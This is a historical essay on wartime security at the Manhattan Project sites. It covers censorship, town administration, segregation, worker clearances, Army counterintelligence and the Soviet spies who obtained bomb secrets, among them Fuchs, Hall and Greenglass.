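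The censors worked outside the site and read incoming and outgoing letters, except official mail. They looked for mentions of the work, the location or the famous people who lived there. Everyone knew about the censorship, so it must have done more to discourage careless remarks than to catch spies, who didn't need to use the mail. The physicist Darragh Nagle later recalled that the censorship "didn't particularly bother" him. The security office also listened to some long-distance telephone calls and reviewed every telegram. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports some mail censorship at Oak Ridge and Hanford too, but much less evidence of it survives.

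Residents' driving licences and even birth certificates gave only P.O. Box 1663 in place of an ordinary address, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Guarding science*. The State of New Mexico agreed to issue licences and accept income-tax forms with numbers in place of names for staff whose identity was secret.

Until the autumn of 1944, Los Alamos residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency. After that they could make trips into the surrounding country, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and Army security men kept watch in the nearby towns. Staff needed the security office's permission for holidays. Their families could not live within 40 miles of the site unless they lived on it, and until the end of the war only people with business there could visit. Scientists could travel to other laboratories if Oppenheimer approved and the security office cleared the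 trip.

Still, people went in and out every day. The mesa had too little housing for its workforce, so by March 1945 about thirty buses a day were running to places within 50 miles. The passengers included the Native American women who worked as maids in the scientists' homes. The Army ran the buses free because it could not otherwise get enough workers. The travel rules also had gaps, since Soviet couriers met their sources in both Santa Fe and Albuquerque.

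### Keeping the sites out of the newspapers

The government had no general power to stop American newspapers from printing what they liked, so it relied on a voluntary code run by Byron Price's Office of Censorship. On 28 June 1943 Price asked editors not to mention "atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting" or anything equivalent. Editors across the country could tell from the request that the government cared about atomic energy, so it worked only if they kept the request itself quiet.

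The District's security staff watched some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips. The District let papers near the sites carry a limited amount of ordinary local news, because people in Knoxville and Pasco could see the traffic and the new arrivals, and a local paper that never mentioned them would have made readers more curious. According to the Nuclear Museum, the papers near Hanford agreed not to write about what was happening at the site. In return, Colonel Franklin Matthias, the officer in charge there, promised to pass on any news they could use and to tell them when the secret came out. He kept the promise on the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

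The worst failure came early in 1944, when John Raper of *The Cleveland Press* came across Los Alamos and wrote an article about it. He gave its name and location, described the military guard, named Oppenheimer as the man in charge, and hinted that the laboratory was making explosives. An enemy agent who read the article would have known where to look and, with some knowledge of physics, could have guessed what the laboratory was for. There is no sign that the article helped Germany or Japan, and the bomb surprised Japan a year and a half later.

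Security officers sometimes objected to minor disclosures. In 1945 Abe Krash, the editor of the University of Chicago's student newspaper, published a profile of Arthur Compton. Two military intelligence officers summoned him and told him that it could alert enemy agents to military research in the city. Krash later called this "kind of preposterous", since anyone could walk into the university's dining hall and see Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard having lunch. The profile added little to what a spy could learn by eating there, although it would have reached readers who never went to Chicago.

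### Who ran the towns

Oak Ridge had no mayor, council or city charter. Tennessee kept sovereignty over the land, but its laws for setting up a town did not fit a closed military area owned entirely by the federal government. The officer who headed the District's facilities division was in effect the town manager. From September 1943, most of the daily work went to the Roane-Anderson Company, which a New York builder, Turner Construction, had set up for the purpose. It collected the rents, ran the cafeterias and laundry, maintained the roads, and paid the guards, police and firemen, who took their orders from the District.

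The company received a fixed monthly fee, $25,000 at first, and the government covered its losses. By the end of 1946 it had spent about $70.5 million and taken in about $25.9 million. Some of the shortfall was deliberate, because the District subsidised buses and dormitories to attract and keep workers. Building the town and its services had cost about $107 million, including $131,034 for guard and police buildings. The theatres, chapels and main recreation halls cost eight times as much as the guard and police buildings. The main expense of keeping workers in a separate town was providing the town itself.

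Discipline on the reservation was informal. By 1944 there were too many offences for the guards to send them all to the county authorities, so that July the District set up a Review Board. Its two lieutenants decided which criminal cases should go to the county and dealt with people who broke the reservation's own rules. The board could act for the district engineer in removing people from the reservation, but it was not a court and could not fine anyone. Since the government owned every house, a resident who was removed presumably lost his home. So many cases involved children that the board added a juvenile department in January 1945. Residents did not elect justices of the peace until August 1946.

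From August 1943, Los Alamos had an elected Town Council of six members, which could only give advice. It recommended shared laundries, a children's play area and changes to the rents. Until the summer of 1946 the council also heard cases of petty offences and could ask guilty residents to pay fines, but the fines were not legally enforceable. An attempt to let residents vote in the 1944 presidential election failed because they lived on a federal reservation. Only those who had kept a legal residence in another state could vote, by absentee ballot. New Mexico still expected all residents to pay its income tax.

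Du Pont had more trouble in the construction camp at Hanford. The beer halls closed at eleven, and the patrol sometimes used tear gas to empty them and then had stones thrown at it outside. It put drunks in the camp jail on Saturday night and bused them to the county seat at Prosser on Sunday morning to make room for those arrested on Sunday night. Campbell had heard that Hanford had as much crime in 1944 as Seattle, though he said he could not prove it. He oversaw the camp's closing in February 1945 and then moved to Richland, the permanent town, where he helped set up a master-key system and ran the laundry and the lost-property office.

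### Evictions and segregation

Families lost their homes to make room for the closed sites. In early 1943 the residents of White Bluffs, Hanford, Richland and smaller places nearby learned that the government had already acquired their land under its war powers, according to the National Park Service. Matthias had orders to buy half a million acres in and around the area. Gosling relates that many owners thought the offers too low and went to court, and that Matthias settled with them because a trial would have taken time. Owners who could afford to sue therefore had an advantage that had little to do with what their land was worth. At Oak Ridge, the Army counted the existing farmhouses among the town's housing, and three of the twelve schools began in buildings that came with the land.

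The Army and its contractors also housed Black workers apart from white ones. At Hanford the barracks and beer halls were segregated, and the *Manhattan District History*'s volume on building the site lists a separate "colored bunkhouse" outside the reservation. Campbell recalled only one racial incident, when the patrol closed the Black workers' beer hall, and he hardly counted that as racial. But he was a white officer in a patrol he said was white, and the people turned out of the hall might have described the closure differently.

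At Oak Ridge, the District spent much less per home on housing for Black residents than on its first family homes. In 1945 it put up 375 prefabricated buildings, called Victory Cottages, which its records mark "for colored occupancy". They held 750 family homes and cost $954,583, or about $1,270 a home. The 3,050 family homes of the first building programme, made of cement and fibre panels, had cost about $6,070 each. Wartime shortages and a shorter expected life for the later buildings may explain part of the gap. Thousands of construction workers, white and Black, lived in even cheaper plywood huts grouped around shared washhouses.

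During a dispute over housing at Los Alamos, Senator Hatch of New Mexico asked the Secretary of War whether the project was discriminating against employees of Spanish ancestry. Groves investigated and reported that it was not. According to his investigation, the site had moved several families of janitors and carpenters, both Anglo and Spanish, into new low-cost units to free their homes for incoming professional staff, and many more Anglo employees than Spanish ones had to live off the site and commute. Hatch had little means of checking this answer, because the Army was investigating its own conduct on a post that outsiders could not visit. The site did enlarge some of the new units, because several families were too large for them.

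## How were workers screened and watched, and what did this catch?

The fences protected the sites only if the Army gave passes to the right people. Everyone who worked on the project needed a clearance. The civilian committees had required this since 1940, and the Army kept the requirement as its contractors began hiring tens of thousands of people.

### Clearing a labourer, a plant operator and a scientist

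The District needed people in almost every occupation, "from common laborers to Nobel Prize winners" (*Manhattan District History*), during a severe labour shortage. Construction labourers usually came through government employment offices or paid recruiters who toured the country. The building unions of the American Federation of Labor supplied most of the skilled craftsmen. When ordinary recruiting failed, the District used special schemes, such as borrowing electricians from their employers for ninety days. Recruiters and union officials looked for people who could do the job and were not responsible for finding spies.

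According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran a security check on each worker, looking for a criminal record and suspicious links to Axis sympathisers. The check often took several weeks, and the FBI sometimes contacted relatives or former employers to settle a doubt. An electrician on loan would have spent a large part of his stay waiting, unless he started work before the check was finished. Workers also signed a pledge of silence. Their clearance level usually depended on their job, so a labourer's was low.

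Plant operators came through the same employment offices and travelling recruiters, and went through much the same check. Once they were at work, the District also watched them as a group. Its officials attended union meetings at Oak Ridge and read the unions' correspondence. The National Labor Relations Board normally held public hearings when workers asked for a union, but these would have revealed classified information. So the Board agreed to set some requests aside, and the District persuaded other unions to withdraw theirs.

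Scientists mostly came through contracts with universities and companies. They received the highest clearances and were more likely to face a second, closer investigation. The CIC Detachment, the District's own unit of the Army's Counter Intelligence Corps, investigated people further when the first check turned up something worrying or too little information. Many of those it investigated were scientists and technicians who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control. Trained people were scarce, so the project's leaders weighed the risk of each doubtful candidate against what he could contribute to the bomb.

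### How deep could 400,000 checks go?

The Army puts the number of background investigations at 400,000. *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (Tagg, 2016) lists them among the responsibilities of John Lansdale, the project's security chief. The Counter Intelligence Corps (CIC) Detachment grew to 148 officers and 161 enlisted agents, an average of about 1,300 investigations each.

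Most of these cannot have been investigations in the usual sense. The Detachment existed for about twenty months before the war ended. If all 309 people had spent six eight-hour days a week on nothing else for that whole time, they would have had about three hours for each name. In practice they had far less, because the Detachment started with only 162 people and its members also guarded scientists, traced leaks and looked into accidents. Tagg (2013), in *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943*, notes that the later total also included technical specialists from outside the Corps. The Army ran some checks before the Detachment existed, which slightly raises the time available for each name.

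So other people must have done most of the checking. The museum credits the FBI. The District also recruited many civilians for its security staff. Its inspectors regularly reviewed clearance procedures at the installations, which suggests that local offices or contractors handled part of the process.

Searching police and intelligence files for a name takes minutes but finds only what somebody has already recorded. Interviewing neighbours, teachers and former employers can reveal much more but takes days. Most workers can only have had a file search.

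The rest of the government had the same problem. The Civil Service Commission, which was supposed to keep Communists and fascists out of federal jobs, fell behind and investigated only a limited number of applicants (Wulf, 1976, *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*). Departments relied almost entirely on the oath and affidavit that new employees signed. These were civil servants, while most of the District's workers were contractors' employees, but trained investigators were scarce everywhere. According to the Counter Intelligence Corps School's *Counter Intelligence Corps History and Mission in World War II*, the Army's corps of counterintelligence agents had shrunk to 15 men in 1933 and was authorised to have only 513 on the eve of Pearl Harbor.

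The District gave most workers a brief check, and may have checked nearly all of them if Wellerstein's estimate of 485,000 wartime hires is right. Such a check would have turned up a convicted thief or a known member of a Nazi organisation.

### The Oppenheimer clearance

Choosing a director for Los Alamos was the hardest test of the policy of weighing risk against usefulness. Groves appointed Oppenheimer in February 1943. Oppenheimer had worked on the project since late 1941 with only an interim clearance from the government's wartime research agency. Groves knew this, and he knew why Oppenheimer might have difficulty getting a full clearance.

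During the 1930s Oppenheimer was drawn to several Communist front organisations and gave money fairly regularly to causes the party supported. His wife, his brother and his sister-in-law were former Communists. He began to seriously doubt the party after the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939, but kept giving to Spanish war relief through party channels until the spring of 1942. The National Counterintelligence Center states that he never joined the party, but historians have disputed this.

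The question came up again within weeks of Oppenheimer's arrival at Los Alamos. Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who ran counterintelligence for the Army's Western Defense Command, was investigating suspected Soviet spying at Berkeley, and some of the suspects were known or thought to be associates of Oppenheimer. On 29 June 1943 Pash reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". He saw three options. Groves could replace Oppenheimer as soon as possible, train a deputy who could take over, or call Oppenheimer to Washington, tell him the government knew all about his Communist connections, and warn him that it would tolerate no leaks.

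Pash recommended the warning. He reasoned that Oppenheimer would want to protect his reputation and the honour he would gain if the bomb worked, and would therefore cooperate with any plan that left him in charge. Pash also wanted to give him two trained counterintelligence men as bodyguards, supposedly to protect him from Axis agents but also to keep a check on him.

On 15 July Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared. A few days later he repeated the order, "irrespective of the information which you have", because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". In 1947 he told the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. He had studied the record himself and concluded that Oppenheimer was fundamentally loyal and too valuable to lose.

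In late August, about six weeks after his clearance, Oppenheimer told Pash on a visit to Berkeley that a friend at the university was acting as a go-between for people at the laboratory there who were passing information to the Soviet Union. He refused to name the friend, saying he was certain the man had stopped. When Groves ordered him to, he named Haakon Chevalier, a professor of Romance languages, who soon lost his university post. The National Counterintelligence Center thinks it unlikely that Chevalier passed on anything secret. To his credit, Oppenheimer had volunteered the warning, and Groves kept him on even though he had withheld a possible spy's name from the officer investigating the case.

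Clearing Oppenheimer turned out well. Los Alamos tested a bomb two years later, and there is no good evidence that he gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. But no one could have predicted this from the reports on him. A background report could show that a man had Communist friends, but not whether he would give them secrets. The Army had a similar report on Clarence Hiskey, a chemist whose former professors called him "an out-and-out Red". He too was allowed to do secret work, and he was already in touch with Soviet military intelligence.

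### The District's counterintelligence force

The Manhattan District shared the job of catching spies with the FBI. In June 1939 Roosevelt had divided responsibility for espionage and sabotage cases between the FBI, the Army and the Navy. From February 1942, their agreement made the Army responsible for its own civilian employees, civilians on military reservations or under military control, and much of the munitions industry. Broadly, the Army therefore watched the project's employees and the FBI watched the foreign agents who approached them.

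At first the project borrowed its investigators. Lansdale, who was on the Army's intelligence staff at the Pentagon, asked each of the Army's regional commands to choose an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the officer's own commanding general. He also ran a small, half-hidden counterintelligence group under the name Investigation Review Branch, which in practice answered to Groves. Late in 1943 the War Department decided to break up its domestic counterintelligence work and transfer it, along with the files on individuals, to other commands. Lansdale could not get an exemption, so Groves moved the whole unit into the Manhattan District that December. It became the CIC Detachment, under Lieutenant Colonel William Parsons, and Lansdale went to Groves's Washington office as his special assistant.

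The Detachment worked from a headquarters at Oak Ridge and eleven branch offices, spread from New York to Pasadena. The officer in charge of a branch usually worked in the local area engineer's office and also served as the engineer's security officer. All the branches sent regular written reports to Oak Ridge, where one office compared them for signs that the same people or methods were turning up at different sites. Groves used the reports to brief his superiors. Some agents' assignments were so secret that the Army referred to those agents by code symbols, and only the finance officer who calculated their pay knew where they were.

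In 1943, when suspected espionage cases seemed to be increasing, Groves chose some of these men to work undercover in the project's own offices, laboratories and plants. They set up listening posts and went through the records of people under suspicion. Permanent surveillance squads followed suspects outside, carrying telephoto lenses, hidden recorders and a camera small enough to hide in the hand. They borrowed equipment from street photographers and got nightclub photographers to take pictures for them. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. Another took a job as a bellhop and became bell captain within a few months. Others posed as electricians, painters, exterminators and gamblers.

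The Detachment also supplied bodyguards, who accompanied Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, almost continuously, and other scientists from time to time. Colonel James Marshall, the first district engineer, had suggested that the guards also drive, to hide their real job and reduce the risk of accidents. Compton's bodyguard was a former Chicago policeman who travelled as his special assistant and served in the local police while Compton lived at Oak Ridge.

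This kind of surveillance took many hours per person, because following a suspect day and night required several agents and a permanent bodyguard needed relief. The same 309 people could check hundreds of thousands of workers briefly or watch a few dozen closely, and the District had to choose whom to watch before it knew who the spies were.

### Leaks, violations and suspected sabotage

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes the District's own totals from the security volume of its history, which the Department of Energy released in 2014. Agents handled more than 1,000 general subversion investigations, over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, about 100 suspected espionage cases and about 200 suspected sabotage cases. They also acted on more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling secret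 material.

Most leaks came from carelessness or ignorance. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached on the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, which they compared unfavourably with the power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. Late that year, several Tennessee newspapers reported a remark by the head of the state's draft system that the works at Oak Ridge were secretly making "a weapon that possibly might be the one to end the war". The Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread far. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand, a reminder about the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again.

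The 1,200 violations are probably a small fraction of those that occurred. Patrols at Los Alamos alone were finding about thirty unlocked documents a week, which would add up to 1,200 in about nine months. The total must include only the cases that somebody wrote up.

The District's own text describes about one hundred suspected instances of espionage, but later accounts have made the figure sound firmer. The National Counterintelligence Center writes that investigations turned up "only about one hundred instances of such activity", which reads as a hundred proven cases. Few cases were established, and those the Center describes in any detail were at Berkeley and Chicago, apart from the spying at Los Alamos that came to light after the war.

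The sabotage cases also started as suspicions. Groves wanted to hear at once of any hint of sabotage, and the Detachment investigated every fire, accident and breakdown without an obvious ordinary cause, including dirt in the Y-12 magnets. In another case, someone had driven nails through the rubber covering of the underground cables that were to bring power to K-25. Investigators never found out who did it, though the evidence pointed strongly to disgruntled employees. The Center concludes that there were no "definitely established incidents of sabotage traceable to enemy agents", which doesn't rule out sabotage by workers or unsolved cases.

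The enemy interrupted production once, by accident. On 10 March 1945 a Japanese balloon carrying bombs drifted across the Pacific and hit a power line in the north-western United States. The bombs did not explode, but the surge reached Hanford, where safety devices briefly shut down all three reactors. More than fifty balloons had been reported along the coast by that February, but none seems to have been aimed at the site.

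### Why was there no sign of Axis spies?

Early in 1944 the project's governing committee reported that it had discovered no Axis espionage, "although there have been suspicious indications". No firmer evidence emerged during the rest of the war. The project's leaders had expected Germany to try hard to spy on it. Either the security system stopped German agents or there were very few of them.

Secrecy surely helped protect the project, as the Army had hoped, but German intelligence was also poorly placed to spy on it. The FBI broke up Germany's largest network in the United States, the Duquesne ring, in 1941. In June 1942 German submarines landed eight saboteurs on the American coast, and one of them, George Dasch, went to the FBI and turned in the others. Both happened before the Army had built anything at Oak Ridge, so the Manhattan District deserves no credit for either. Germany also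 had few sympathisers left in America who might have got work in a physics laboratory, and most of the refugee scientists in those laboratories had fled from Hitler.

The Soviet Union is a better test of the system, because Soviet intelligence did try and had willing helpers. Its sources at Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos had been through the clearance process and worked inside the project. A German service with as many sympathisers in American science would probably have got in too. The lack of Axis spying was therefore due more to Germany and Japan themselves than to the District's defences, although how much more cannot be measured.

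### Soviet contacts at Berkeley

By February 1943 the FBI and Western Defense Command knew that the Soviet Union was receiving information about the work of Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory at the University of California, which had developed the magnetic process used at Y-12. In October 1942, a leading West Coast Communist had advised a party member employed at the laboratory to keep his job so that he could learn about the secret work there. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the employee and other Communists or sympathisers at the laboratory gave information to party members, who passed it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. In April 1943, investigators found evidence that a senior official at the Soviet embassy had given a West Coast Communist leader money for espionage.

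Western Defense Command soon identified the employees involved. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and put them in harmless posts where it could watch them. This was a success compared with the later cases, because the Army acted within months. It is less clear how much the Soviet Union had learned. Klehr and Haynes write in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023) that Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist who was later publicly named as an alleged spy, lost his place on the project before he knew any secrets.

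In another case, less than a year after Oppenheimer's warning, a scientist from the laboratory met officials from the Soviet consulate. According to the Center, he told them about reactors, some chemical data and the British scientists who had recently arrived. The laboratory dismissed him too. He was probably Martin Kamen, who lost his job there over his contacts with Soviet officers. Klehr and Haynes found no evidence that he took large amounts of information. Soviet officials made no further known attempts at Berkeley.

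### Clarence Hiskey and Arthur Adams

The Chicago case went further. The FBI had opened a file on Hiskey's Communist activities in 1941, when he was teaching at the University of Tennessee. He still joined the project's laboratory at Columbia University in New York, despite the file and what his former professors had told Army investigators. Groves had not yet taken charge, so his policy was not the cause, but the civilians who ran the work had also needed chemists. Hiskey's superior, the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, had to warn him at least once not to discuss his work with unauthorized people.

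In March 1942 Hiskey told an old friend from the University of Wisconsin over dinner that he was working on a radioactive bomb. The friend was a courier for Soviet foreign intelligence, which then tried for a long time to recruit Hiskey and failed. Hiskey was already working for a rival service, the GRU, which was Soviet military intelligence.

Hiskey's contact in the GRU was Arthur Adams, who had entered the United States from Canada in 1938 using a false birth record, as the treasurer of an engineering company that seems never to have done any business. Hiskey later admitted meeting him at a New York record shop in 1941, but insisted that they shared only a taste for left-wing songs. Adams kept in touch when Hiskey moved to the Metallurgical Laboratory in October 1943.

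Army security officers began to worry about Hiskey only in 1944, after a tip that he was a Communist, which the government already knew. They watched him meet Adams, and notes that agents found when they broke into Adams's hotel room showed that Adams knew about the project. The Army then called Hiskey up, which it could do because he held a reserve commission. The day after he received the notice, he met Adams in Chicago, then flew to Cleveland to arrange for Adams to meet another project chemist, John Chapin. On the plane, he told the undercover Army investigator sitting next to him that capitalism had to go and that some people would lose their heads in the process.

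A few days later Hiskey left for a base in northern Canada. On the way, another investigator searched his luggage and found a notebook with seven pages of top-secret notes outlining the project. The Army quietly confiscated the luggage, and Hiskey never reported the loss. He later worked on flame-throwers in Hawaii. The Chicago laboratory dismissed the other employees suspected of helping Adams.

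By then most of the damage was done. A letter from Adams that reached Moscow on 13 June 1944 reported that the Americans were building a bomb with uranium and plutonium and named Oppenheimer and Fermi among the physicists in charge. It wrongly listed Mississippi as a plant site alongside New Mexico, and left out Tennessee and Washington State. Samples of uranium and beryllium and about 1,000 pages of film came with the letter. In August, the head of the GRU forwarded another 3,869 pages from Adams to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official in the Soviet bomb programme. The FBI started following Adams late that month, when the Army handed over the case. Some of this material may not have come from Hiskey, because Adams had stayed at a Chicago hotel at least eight times before Hiskey moved to the city and may have had another source.

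### Why the suspects never stood trial

Hiskey's notebook would probably have been enough for a court-martial, because he had taken secret notes that he had orders to hand in. The Army decided against one because a trial would have drawn attention to the project. When the FBI asked in January 1945 what to do if Adams tried to leave the country, the Army wanted him stopped but not charged with espionage, again because it feared exposing the project. The government was also reluctant to quarrel with an ally. The FBI settled for a sealed complaint accusing Adams of breaking the rules for registering foreigners and lying on his draft registration. It would use the complaint only if he tried to leave.

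These reasons mostly disappeared in August 1945, but the evidence was still weak. The FBI's best find was a page of notes mentioning K-25 at Oak Ridge. Agents had found it in Adams's locked briefcase after breaking into his hotel room without a warrant in October 1944, so no court would have admitted it. The Army, not the FBI, had seen Hiskey and Adams together, and no one had seen Hiskey hand over a document. Chapin admitted only in 1946 that the two men had tried to recruit him, and said he had refused.

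The FBI lost Adams in February 1945 when he jumped into a taxi. Agents then found him on a train to Chicago and followed him as far as Portland, Oregon, where he realised he was being followed and turned back. A newspaper published a thinly disguised version of his story that December. On 23 January 1946, the day the FBI approved a plan to interview him, he disappeared for good. By 1956 the Bureau had learned that he was living in Moscow. Hiskey refused to answer most questions from Congress, was acquitted of contempt, and worked in industry until he retired. He died in 1998, still denying that he had been a spy.

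The same worries about publicity probably explain why nobody put the Berkeley suspects on trial during the war. Quietly moving people out ended their access and kept the bomb out of the newspapers. But it meant that nobody had to answer questions under threat of prison about who else was involved. Moving people out also took time, which Hiskey used to put Adams in touch with a possible replacement.

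### The official verdict

According to the *Manhattan District History*, prompt action in each espionage case "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". The same page praises the agents' "skill and ingenuity" and describes their disguises. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) dates the page to 1944, although other volumes of the history run to the end of 1946. The Department of Energy accidentally left the page out when it declassified the rest, and published it in September 2014 after someone noticed the gap.

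The verdict was wrong even about a case the District had detected, since Adams's film reached Moscow before the FBI began following him. It was also wrong about Los Alamos, where the agents had not detected the spies who were handing over the implosion bomb's design.

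## Who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and how?

At least seven people with access to the atomic project gave its secrets to the Soviet Union, and the Western Allies did not notice until the war was over. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer worked at Los Alamos. George Koval worked at Oak Ridge and then at a plant in Dayton, Ohio. Alan Nunn May worked at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, and Russell McNutt was an engineer in New York with the firm that designed K-25.

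The evidence ranges from full confessions to remarks that an informant overheard. Some of it comes from Venona, the American programme that decrypted wartime Soviet intelligence cables, and some from notes that the journalist Alexander Vassiliev took in the archives of the KGB, as the Soviet foreign intelligence service was later called. Its rival was the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service. The table leaves out McNutt because it is not clear what he handed over.

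| | Job | How he became a source | What he passed | Main evidence | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist, New York and Los Alamos | Volunteered, 1942 | Uranium separation, implosion design | Venona, confession | 1949 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | Volunteered, 1944 | Staff and projects at Los Alamos, basics of implosion | Venona | To the FBI by 1950, publicly in 1995 |
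| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | Recruited by his family, 1944 | Sketches of lens moulds and of the bomb | Confession, Venona | 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Through a friend of his brother | Unknown | FBI informant, KGB notes | To the FBI in 1955, publicly in 2019 |
| George Koval | Army radiation safety, Oak Ridge and Dayton | GRU agent since the 1930s | Oak Ridge plants, the bomb's initiator | Russian state award | Years after he left in 1948 |
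| Alan Nunn May | Physicist, Montreal | Approached by Soviet officers | Uranium samples, a written report | Defector's papers, confession | 1945 |

### Getting a source inside

Soviet intelligence probably first heard of the bomb from Britain. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), the historian says one early source was John Cairncross, secretary to the minister whose committee oversaw British atomic research. A first, vague report came from New York in late 1941. A few months later, Moscow told the KGB's officers there to make the American project a priority and named leading scientists to approach. The officers had no success with any of them.

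The Soviets also turned away a volunteer. In 1943, Haynes relates, the physicist Boris Podolsky, who had written a famous paper with Einstein, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington with a memorandum on uranium separation. He was not on the Manhattan Project and wanted a scientific post in the Soviet Union instead of joining it. The Soviet Union already had plenty of good theorists, and the KGB was looking for people who knew how to turn the theory into a working bomb.

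The KGB began to have more success in 1944, mostly through luck. Fuchs arrived with a group of British scientists, and Hall sought out Soviet intelligence himself. The Army drafted the other three, Greenglass, Seborer and Koval, and assigned them to its Special Engineer Detachment, which provided technically trained soldiers for the project.

McNutt was a more ordinary recruit. Julius Rosenberg, an electrical engineer in New York who ran a large ring of industrial spies, knew him as a fellow Communist from their student days and urged him to get a job at Kellex, which designed K-25. The KGB then wanted McNutt to move to Oak Ridge, but he had put money into a summer resort in upstate New York and did not want to take his family to Tennessee, so he stayed in the design office.

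### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1930 and fled to England after the Nazis took power. In 1941 he joined the British bomb project. The National Archives in London, which holds the British security service's files on him, puts his offer to the Russians in 1942, a year earlier than Haynes does. In his confession, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he wrote that at first he thought he would tell the Russian authorities only that work on the bomb was going on.

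The GRU handled Klaus Fuchs in England, then transferred him to the KGB when he sailed for the United States late in 1943, for reasons nobody outside the two services knows. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, the process used at the K-25 plant. He was one of three British scientists with complete access to that work at Columbia University, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In August 1944 he moved to the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where he specialised in implosion until he left in June 1946.

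The Army's official history dates the first material Klaus Fuchs passed to June 1945, more than a year too late. His courier was Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist, who first met him in New York in early 1944. Gold told the FBI in 1950 that Fuchs had given him information five times: twice in New York in the spring and summer of 1944, once in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in early 1945, and twice in Santa Fe, in June and September 1945. Soviet cables support the early dates. The messages that identified Fuchs ran from 15 June to 14 November 1944, according to the Armed Forces Security Agency, which had taken over the codebreaking (AFSA 1950). So Fuchs had given the Soviet Union material on uranium separation before he went to Los Alamos.

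Fuchs's move to Los Alamos cut him off from the KGB for about half a year. He stopped turning up for meetings, and the KGB did not know where he had gone. Gold's Soviet superior gave him Fuchs's New York address. Gold went there with a Thomas Mann novel in which he had written Fuchs's name and address, so that he could pretend to be returning it, but Fuchs had left. Gold then tried the home of Fuchs's sister in Cambridge, but the family was away on holiday. He went back in the autumn and left a telephone number, and Fuchs got in touch when he visited his sister early in 1945. The secrecy around Los Alamos thus delayed the best Soviet source on the bomb but did not stop him.

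### Theodore Hall

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18, and his professors recommended him for the project. He learned the purpose of Los Alamos only when he got there. He was a young Communist, and in October 1944, around his nineteenth birthday, he went to New York on leave to find someone in Soviet intelligence. He tried the Communist Party's office and eventually met Sergey Kurnakov, a military writer for a Soviet paper. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014), he gave Kurnakov a report on the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic science of the implosion bomb.

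Saville Sax, Hall's college roommate, had encouraged him to pass secrets and later made the first trip to New Mexico to collect more information. On 12 November 1944, before the two had cover names, the Soviet officers in New York sent Moscow a cable that gave both their real names. After the war Hall moved to the University of Chicago, and the museum says he went on to pass information about the hydrogen bomb. In 1997 he said he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons was dangerous. He came close to admitting what he had done but never confessed in detail, as Fuchs had.

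### David Greenglass

Greenglass was a machinist with no scientific training. His brother-in-law, Rosenberg, could not go to New Mexico himself because the Army already knew he was a Communist, so he recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who could visit her husband without attracting attention. In November 1944 she visited and told him, based on information from Soviet intelligence, that he was working on an atomic bomb. Compartmentalization had kept this from him.

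Greenglass made moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focus an explosion inwards on to the plutonium. He described the lenses to a Soviet officer in a car in New York, gave sketches and notes to Gold in June 1945, and later gave Rosenberg a crude drawing of the whole bomb with twelve pages of explanation. He also supplied a list of people at Los Alamos who he thought might agree to spy. He had joined the Young Communist League as a teenager, but the Joint Committee thought money was a separate motive. He took $850 during the war and another $5,000 in 1950 to flee the country.

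### From Santa Fe to Moscow

Gold's trip in June 1945 is the best-documented delivery. He took trains to Chicago and Albuquerque, then a bus to Santa Fe. On the afternoon of 2 June, Fuchs drove down from Los Alamos in his own car. The fences and badges there were meant to stop people without passes, and Fuchs had one. According to the historian Jon Hunner in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, Fuchs picked Gold up and drove to the Castillo Street Bridge, where he opened his briefcase and handed over plans for the plutonium bomb. He also told Gold that the work had made tremendous progress and that the first test would be in New Mexico in July. They agreed to meet again in September.

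Gold took the bus back to Albuquerque the same day, could not find a hotel room, and slept in the hallway of a rooming house. He then called on Greenglass at the apartment that Greenglass's wife, Ruth, had rented in the city. According to Famous Trials, Greenglass testified at the Rosenbergs' trial that Gold had to identify himself with half of a cut-up Jell-O box, and that Ruth had the other half. Gold collected the sketches and headed back east.

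Around 5 June, in New York, Gold gave both sets of papers to Anatoli Yakovlev, a KGB officer working as Soviet vice consul, whom he knew as "John". The papers went to Moscow in the diplomatic pouch, which American officials could not open. When they met again about two weeks later, Yakovlev said that everything had been sent off immediately and called Greenglass's material "extremely excellent and very valuable". He then spent two and a half hours going over every detail of the two meetings at which Gold had collected the papers.

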